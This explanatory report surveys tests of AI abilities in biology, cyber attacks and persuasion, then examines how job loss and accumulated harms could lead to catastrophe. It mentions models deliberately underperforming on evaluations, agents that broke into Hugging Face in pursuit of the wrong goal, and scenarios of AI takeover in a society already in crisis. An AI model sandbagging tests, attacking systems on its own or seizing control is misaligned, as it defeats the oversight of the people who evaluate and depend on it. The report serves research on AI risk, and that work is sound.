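Researchers have now tested AI systems in all three areas Sotala named: biology, cyber operations and persuasion. To interpret the results, we need to know which people the systems competed against and whether the systems were specialised tools or general-purpose models. A dangerous ability in a specialised tool would show that a system can be dangerous without broad abilities. If only general-purpose models have the ability, we can conclude at most that they became dangerous before they became superintelligent.

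### Specialised tools for chemistry and biology

An early case of a narrow system with a dangerous ability was MegaSyn, software that the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses to design molecules that might work as medicines. The company normally uses toxicity data to avoid harmful side effects, but its researchers tried looking for toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new substances that might be poisonous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) brought the problem to other AI researchers' attention.

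MegaSyn only designs molecules, so the episode shows that narrow software can do one step of weapons work. It doesn't show how much the software would help a competent chemist, because there was no human baseline. Much of the work would also remain, since somebody would still have to make the substance and use it.

Biologists have many tools of this type, such as ones that predict how a protein will fold or what a mutation will do. Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the danger is that these tools might help an expert do something nobody could do before, whereas a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do.

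The best-known attempt to measure this danger is the Global Risk Index, by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Vishnoi explains that the index scores tools on how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can get them. Of the 57 state-of-the-art tools it covers, RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

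The 13 high-risk tools make up 23 percent of the 57, the figure given in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. It adds that 61.5 percent of the high-risk tools, or 8 of the 13, are fully open source, so anyone can copy them and their developers can't take them back.

The 23 percent applies only to the leading biological AI tools covered by the index. A Red rating is a judgment of what a tool could enable, not an experimental measure of what people manage to do with it. The index does not name the tools, which is prudent but makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check. As of early 2026, biological tools could not be used to design a new pathogen with pandemic potential from scratch, because scientists know too little about what makes a pathogen virulent or easy to transmit.

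### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people who have no training, in the largest trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless laboratory virus.

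The researchers gave 77 randomly assigned people access to the internet and the leading general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. This design comes close to the "limit eval" that Karnofsky wanted for basic biological weapons.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no task showed a significant difference. The most notable of the four was growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about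 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models reduced the chance of success.

The trial could have missed a real benefit of chatbots to novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the actual rates were so low that there was little to compare. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. However, the upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people using these models.

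Over the eight weeks, participants who had access to models came to find them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model's answer is wrong, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial was easier than real weapons work in some ways, because the researchers supplied a stocked laboratory and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

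### What developers conclude about biology

Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic said it was treating its general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating a model as having a capability is a precaution that a company can take without proof that novices succeed.

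Anthropic found the higher threshold, CB-2, much harder to judge for Mythos 5, which it released in June. It decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Those two statements are compatible partly because of how Anthropic now words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed the wording in 2026. The old threshold covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The new one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard looks harder to meet. A model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its specialists, and Mythos 5 may be such a model.

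OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the general-purpose models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical on OpenAI's own scale. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, independently tested Astra, including a version without safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump.

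The newer biology tests go beyond quizzes, but they still take place on a computer. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to predict which hypotheses a set of 21 unpublished experimental results would support. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Hong's trial shows that good results on a computer may not carry over to a laboratory bench.

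Tests might also underestimate a model if it performs worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, raises sandbagging as a general worry but offers no evidence that it happened in the biology tests.

### Cyber operations

The evidence on hacking is stronger because real attacks also take place on computers, so a simulation can match them much more closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours.

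In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second range, called Cooling Tower. A much harder range called Zero Energy followed in December and is described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

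| Date of report | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

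AISI also measures the pace of progress with a set of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and asked experts to estimate the rest. It works out how long a task can be, in expert time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to measure how far the best models have advanced. AISI calls these tasks its "narrow cyber suite", but the models it tests on them are general-purpose.

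The early ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access.

Zero Energy answers part of this objection. AISI spent five months building the range, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no earlier range had prompted models to do. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*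 (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.

Some conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' built-in protections. The range had automated defences but no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

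OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

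Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful use, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The Critical rating therefore led OpenAI to add safeguards but not to withhold the model.

A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, since calling it "too dangerous" can be good advertising, but there is also outside evidence here. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test models against real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. It also reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved and that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target.

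Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its developer's safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests. By July 2026 AISI had found a smaller gap, although it warned that the result did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. People in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models from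 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to persuade by giving information.

The human opponents were much stronger than the crowd workers in earlier studies. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The fundraisers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

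| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI won because it could say more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

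In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

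Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion depends on how many minds an AI can change per dollar. The fundraisers earned 140 pounds an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about 33 pounds. Six AI replies of 294 words each would cost around ten cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, which Infobae gives as 40 dollars per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). By Karnofsky's measure, the AI far outperformed the fundraisers in the experiment.

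In a real campaign, most of the cost would be getting people to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about 12 pounds an hour, so 14 minutes of a person's attention cost 2.80 pounds, many times the cost of generating the AI's text. Unpaid voters may not stay that long. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and the experiments didn't test spoken conversation, where human persuaders might do better.

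There is less evidence on systems specialised for persuasion. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which is built for competitive policy debate and draws on a huge collection of debate evidence. Expert coaches preferred its arguments to those written by people. But the coaches were assessing the quality of the debate cases, not whether they would change anybody's mind.

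### Whether narrow systems are enough

These abilities did not arrive together. By November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. Months earlier, general-purpose models had out-argued champion debaters, while Anthropic still judged that its models fell short of its higher biological threshold. None of these systems comes close to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which supports Sotala's claim that individual dangerous abilities can arrive before superintelligence does.

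This evidence doesn't show that any system has reached the level needed for a catastrophe. A developer sets its threshold where it thinks it needs stronger safeguards, which may be well below the level at which ten million people could die. AISI's ranges end when a model controls a simulated company, and stopping a country's power and food supplies would take much more. In the persuasion experiments, an advantage of several points shrank to 1.5 within months.

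The main cyber and persuasion findings all come from general-purpose models, so they don't show whether a narrow system could do the same. Companies build general models because they can sell them for many uses, and evaluators test what companies build. In AISI's account of Zero Energy, the models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. That knowledge is broad but all about computers, so a system trained only on computing might do as well. Training such a system and running it on Zero Energy would be a fair test.

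Biology has the clearest examples of specialised tools, but the evidence that they could cause harm on their own is weak. It consists mainly of a list of molecules from 2022 and an index that rates what tools could enable. The trial with novices tested general-purpose chatbots, so it isn't evidence about specialised tools.

Nearly all of this evidence is about misuse, because people gave the system its goal in the tests. It shows what an attacker could do with a model, but little about whether a model would attack by itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are better evidence on that question, and they were general-purpose too.

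The most dangerous system might combine general and narrow AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines how general-purpose agents, which can plan and use other software, might operate specialised biological tools. RAND has tested seven leading agents on choosing the right tool for a task and on working with two such tools, and found that technical barriers remain. If agents overcome these barriers, a novice could have an agent run a tool that now requires an expert. The new capability would come from the narrow tool, and the general model would make it available to more people.

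## How could job loss and other present harms lead to a catastrophe?

Tests of biology, hacking and persuasion measure abilities that somebody could attack with. Some writers think AI could also bring about a catastrophe without an attack, through harms that usually count as milder, including job loss. They describe three routes:

- Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Nothing has to collapse, and the economy may even boom.
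- Accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock brings it down.
- An existential risk factor is anything that raises the chance of some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

Present harms could lead to a catastrophe with or without a triggering event, and the two paths are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a triggering event. But its flowchart shows AI displacing workers until they can't afford basic needs, which requires no such event. The difference matters for prevention because spare power stations would help a society survive a shock but would not help people whom employers and governments no longer need.

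### How people could lose their leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because they can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI removes that need, people lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

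The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have most of the money, which they earn because firms need their labour. If AI does the work, the money will go to whoever owns the machines, and firms will make what those owners want. Workers will also lose the power to refuse to do things they find repugnant, because a company could replace them with software.

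Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why employers would replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while each new worker takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Finally, people may stop learning skills before machines have mastered them. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years may decide not to become a radiologist, and the resulting shortage would give hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

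People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and households buy 70 of them. If the economy grows twentyfold and households' share falls to 7 percent, they will buy 140 units, twice as many as before, but firms will make 93 percent of their sales to other buyers, perhaps mostly companies building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. That could happen if machines outbid them for land and energy, or if feeding people became too small a business to sustain its supply chains.

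Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that spread from person to person, sometimes even when they do harm. This harm has always been limited, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to pass it on. If AI systems write, select and circulate much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

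Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could produce a similar persona in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little actual harm. One chatbot persona is weak evidence for a change in how culture evolves, but it suggests that one model's behavior can spread to others through text on the internet.

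Government matters most, because people usually expect it to correct failures elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that states became more responsive because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If AI companies later supply 90 of every 100 dollars, the same strike would cost it at most 10 of those dollars. Some oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, are already in a similar position. Their rulers can listen less to citizens because they don't need citizens' taxes.

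Soldiers and police restrain governments too, since they may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. Autonomous weapons that worked as intended would not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it formed. The law could also become harder to use if AI systems draft and interpret statutes, because the statutes may grow too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help.

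Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture can corrupt one another as well as keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one of the three can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can meet their basic needs, but they depend on the government for their living while the government doesn't depend on them. Full automation would make some such transfer necessary, so replacing lost wages could leave people with less political leverage.

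### From unemployment to loss of control

These harms could lead to a catastrophe without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that evolutionary pressure will probably favour selfish AI systems and may lead to human extinction. They also quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are fast too. The companies end up selling to one another in a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a production web, and have no commercial reason to protect people.

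Sotala puts more weight on dependence. In his "gradual takeover", which resembles an argument he and Yampolskiy made earlier, ordinary upgrades turn some of the narrow systems that people rely on into general ones. People know it is risky to let the systems make all the decisions, but by then they have built a great deal around them, and the systems are profitable and good at giving people what they want. Narrow AI and general AI are two stages of one process here, with no clear date when one becomes the other.

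Unemployment contributes to this process in two ways. When people stop doing a job, fewer of them remember how to do it, so taking it back from machines becomes harder. Unemployed people also have less money and can't threaten to strike, so they have little power to demand that people take the work back.

But if the owners of the machines still direct them, mass unemployment leaves a few people in control. That could be terrible, but people as a whole lose control only if owners and officials also hand over decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. This prediction could be wrong even if the one about jobs is right.

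Numerical estimates of the danger are hard to take seriously. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI, most likely in the 2030s, and die out as a result. This figure is a personal judgement about events with no precedent.

### What voters, owners and strikers could do

People who lose their jobs keep their legal rights. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who own shares in AI companies would also keep them.

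Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and a government that didn't need its citizens would lose less by ignoring them. Pensioners are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because the officials who pay their pensions and the police who guard the polling stations are people, most of whom expect to retire one day. Still, pensioners show that a group can keep its political power for decades after it stops working, as long as the institutions around it keep functioning.

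Owning existing wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth a new technology creates. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and mostly did not go hungry, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Ownership also doesn't protect the many workers who have no investments.

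Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out politics, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and treats people as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the union of American screenwriters contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

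Past resistance by workers is less reassuring than it looks. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that an uprising could succeed against security forces equipped with AI. They also warn that countries that hold back on AI may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least say.

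Which side is right probably depends on timing. People can force employers and governments to accept limits on AI while those institutions still need them, but may not be able to afterward. They may see no reason to act in time, because few voters protest when their pay is rising, and in Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse.

Resistance might also end badly. Jedlička imagines a conflict between a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and a bloc of people who have lost their work or autonomy to AI. He thinks it could break out before the technology matures, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely but a violent breakdown more likely.

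### Many smaller harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive one, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or permanently cripples humanity. In the accumulative one, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She argues that writers who sort AI risks into "existential" and "social" overlook the possibility that social risks add up to an existential one.

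Her mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to whatever depends on it, and grows along the way. When a power station fails, for example, the extra load can knock out other stations, and past a certain threshold the whole grid goes down, even though the original fault was minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and far fewer new ones have appeared. Companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of global wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on facts, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can break into household appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.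 Markets collapse, riots break out, disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In this scenario, job loss makes people poor and angry before the blackout, so they respond to it worse than they otherwise would have. Job loss does not trigger the collapse itself.

The scenario doesn't fit the accumulative hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the attack in her scenario hits the power grids of three continents at once, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To support the hypothesis, she would need to show that people could have recovered from the same attack without the job losses and deepfakes, and an invented scenario can't show that.

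In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of harm on its own and an epidemic would do 20. If the epidemic arrives while the hospitals' computers are down, the total might be 60 instead of 30.

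Bales relies mainly on the idea that each harm can reduce society's capacity to deal with the others, and less on particular pairs of harms. Repeated emergencies exhaust staff and use up money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people, who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, may not notice how bad things are and may have little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

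Bales links unemployment to catastrophe through what he calls the social contract. He draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and by Peter Turchin (not the Turchin of the 2018 classification of AI risks). As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to gain some of the elite's power. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from others who feel left behind. Dealing with the resulting instability can leave a government unable to do much else. Unemployment doesn't have to be permanent for this to happen, and Bales notes that it could rise for a time even if AI eventually creates enough new jobs.

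Unemployment could also make loss of control more likely if it helped push society into crisis. Bales argues that the usual doubts about an AI takeover carry less weight in a society that is already in crisis. Its people would be slower to notice a takeover attempt and to agree on a response, and they might already have given AI systems a lot of power. An AI too weak to take over a stable society could then succeed.

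The main objection to accumulative risk is that societies recover. Kasirzadeh herself notes that humanity survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilizations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than those civilizations were, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But a crisis that spreads quickly need not be permanent. Covid disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere, and most of them recovered, so the example supports her critics at least as well as it supports her. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack has the same weakness, since Britain's National Health Service survived the WannaCry attack despite its cost of 92 million pounds.

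A collapse would be permanent only if something prevented the survivors from rebuilding. The outcomes Bales considers include two that could do this, an entrenched dictatorship and an AI takeover. In those cases, though, the dictator or the AI would be what prevents recovery, and the accumulated harms would only make it easier for one of them to take power.

Harms can also lead to remedies. In footnotes, Bales grants that a dramatic accident might encourage careful regulation, that AI might make governments more capable, and that living through a crisis might make people warier of AI. He sets these effects aside because he is examining how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it considers how a space mission might fail. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and he doesn't claim that it does.

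### Making other disasters more likely

Present harms could matter even if they never bring society close to collapse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) ask how AI affects the disasters that people already worried about. Their central term, "existential risk factor", comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes us less able to respond to one, though it may not be one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones.

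Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and none of their main examples requires AGI. Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and draw attention and money away from other dangers. It could also lead developers to cut corners on safety, which would matter a great deal if they were building an AGI. Social media recommendation systems can spread falsehoods about vaccines during a pandemic, or about climate change. AI adds little to the risk from asteroids and volcanoes because it won't make them more frequent, though a distracted government would still respond badly to them.

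They focus on power and information rather than jobs, but mass unemployment would meet the definition if it left governments too weak or too busy to handle a pandemic. Bales similarly suggests in a footnote that a loss of societal capacity could leave us more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1.5 percent without mass unemployment and 2 percent with it, and that mass unemployment is 60 percent likely. The overall chance is then

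0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.8%

The prospect of mass unemployment therefore adds 0.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that increase equals 24 million expected deaths. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use this kind of reasoning to argue that even unlikely paths to extinction deserve attention.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. Unemployment might raise the risk only if it causes serious unrest and the unrest then weakens the government. If each of those two steps is also 60 percent likely, the whole chain has a 21.6 percent chance and adds only about 0.11 points. Benefits could also offset the risk. If AI had a 40 percent chance of improving medicine enough to lower the risk by 0.75 points, that would cancel the original 0.3. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could help people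 deal with existential risks, but they leave out most of its benefits and don't try to estimate the net effect. They can therefore show how AI might raise particular risks, but not that it raises the total.

A critic could add that nobody can tell whether the chance of something that has never happened is 1.5 or 2 percent. The definition is also broad enough to cover almost any misfortune, since bad harvests and banking scandals distract governments too.

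The best reply is that researchers can test each link in a chain separately. They can study whether false posts about a vaccine stop people from getting it without waiting for a pandemic that threatens humanity. So far, some links look weak. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions faded within months. The link from AI to more capable attackers looks stronger, given how well models now perform on simulated company networks.

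### What would count as evidence

The three routes predict different things, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

| Route | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share of income falls far below 60 percent, and governments then cut schools, services or voting rights without paying a political price. | Labour's share falls, but voters still pass and enforce laws that cost AI companies a lot of money. |
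| Accumulative risk | Countries take longer and longer to recover from similar blackouts, cyberattacks and epidemics, especially where AI has done the most harm. | Recovery times stay the same or shorten, and each crisis leads to repairs. |
| Existential risk factors | Nuclear powers abandon arms agreements, or developers skip safety tests, because a rival is ahead in AI. | Rivals keep their agreements while competing over AI, and AI helps health services detect outbreaks sooner. |

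Kulveit and colleagues propose further ways to measure disempowerment. Statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. Researchers could measure how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, and how much popular entertainment people still create. None of these numbers alone would show whether people are losing control. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may have lost control of its purchasing or may just have bought a good tool, and Kulveit and colleagues say that how to tell the two apart is an open research question.

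As of late 2026, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the countries with good data, so disempowerment through job loss appears to have barely begun. Accumulative risk is harder to assess. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model how the harms worsen one another, test those models against history, and identify early signs that a society is close to its threshold.

The most convincing evidence of disempowerment would be that people tried to take decisions back from AI systems and failed, but it would come too late to be of much use. Organisations could run small tests earlier. For example, a tax office or a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a week to find out whether its staff can still do the work.

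## How does the choice of scope change which risks come first?

Nobody can deal with every harm from AI at once. If a government pays a hospital to switch off its AI systems for a week, for example, it can't spend the same money on retraining clerks or monitoring for engineered viruses. Each organisation therefore needs a scope, a rule for deciding which AI systems and harms it covers. This rule often determines which risk comes first before anybody has compared the risks.

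Many researchers have divided AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term". In 2018 Seth Baum described a split between "presentists", who want to focus on existing AI and AI that is coming soon, and "futurists", who want to focus on AI that might radically transform the world. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, report that the split has caused hostility. Some presentists call long-term concerns overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some futurists say the problems they study matter far more than any near-term concern.

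### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several things. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. An issue can meet both definitions. Agents that pursue the wrong goal become more dangerous as AI advances, but people have had to grapple with them at least since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

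Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
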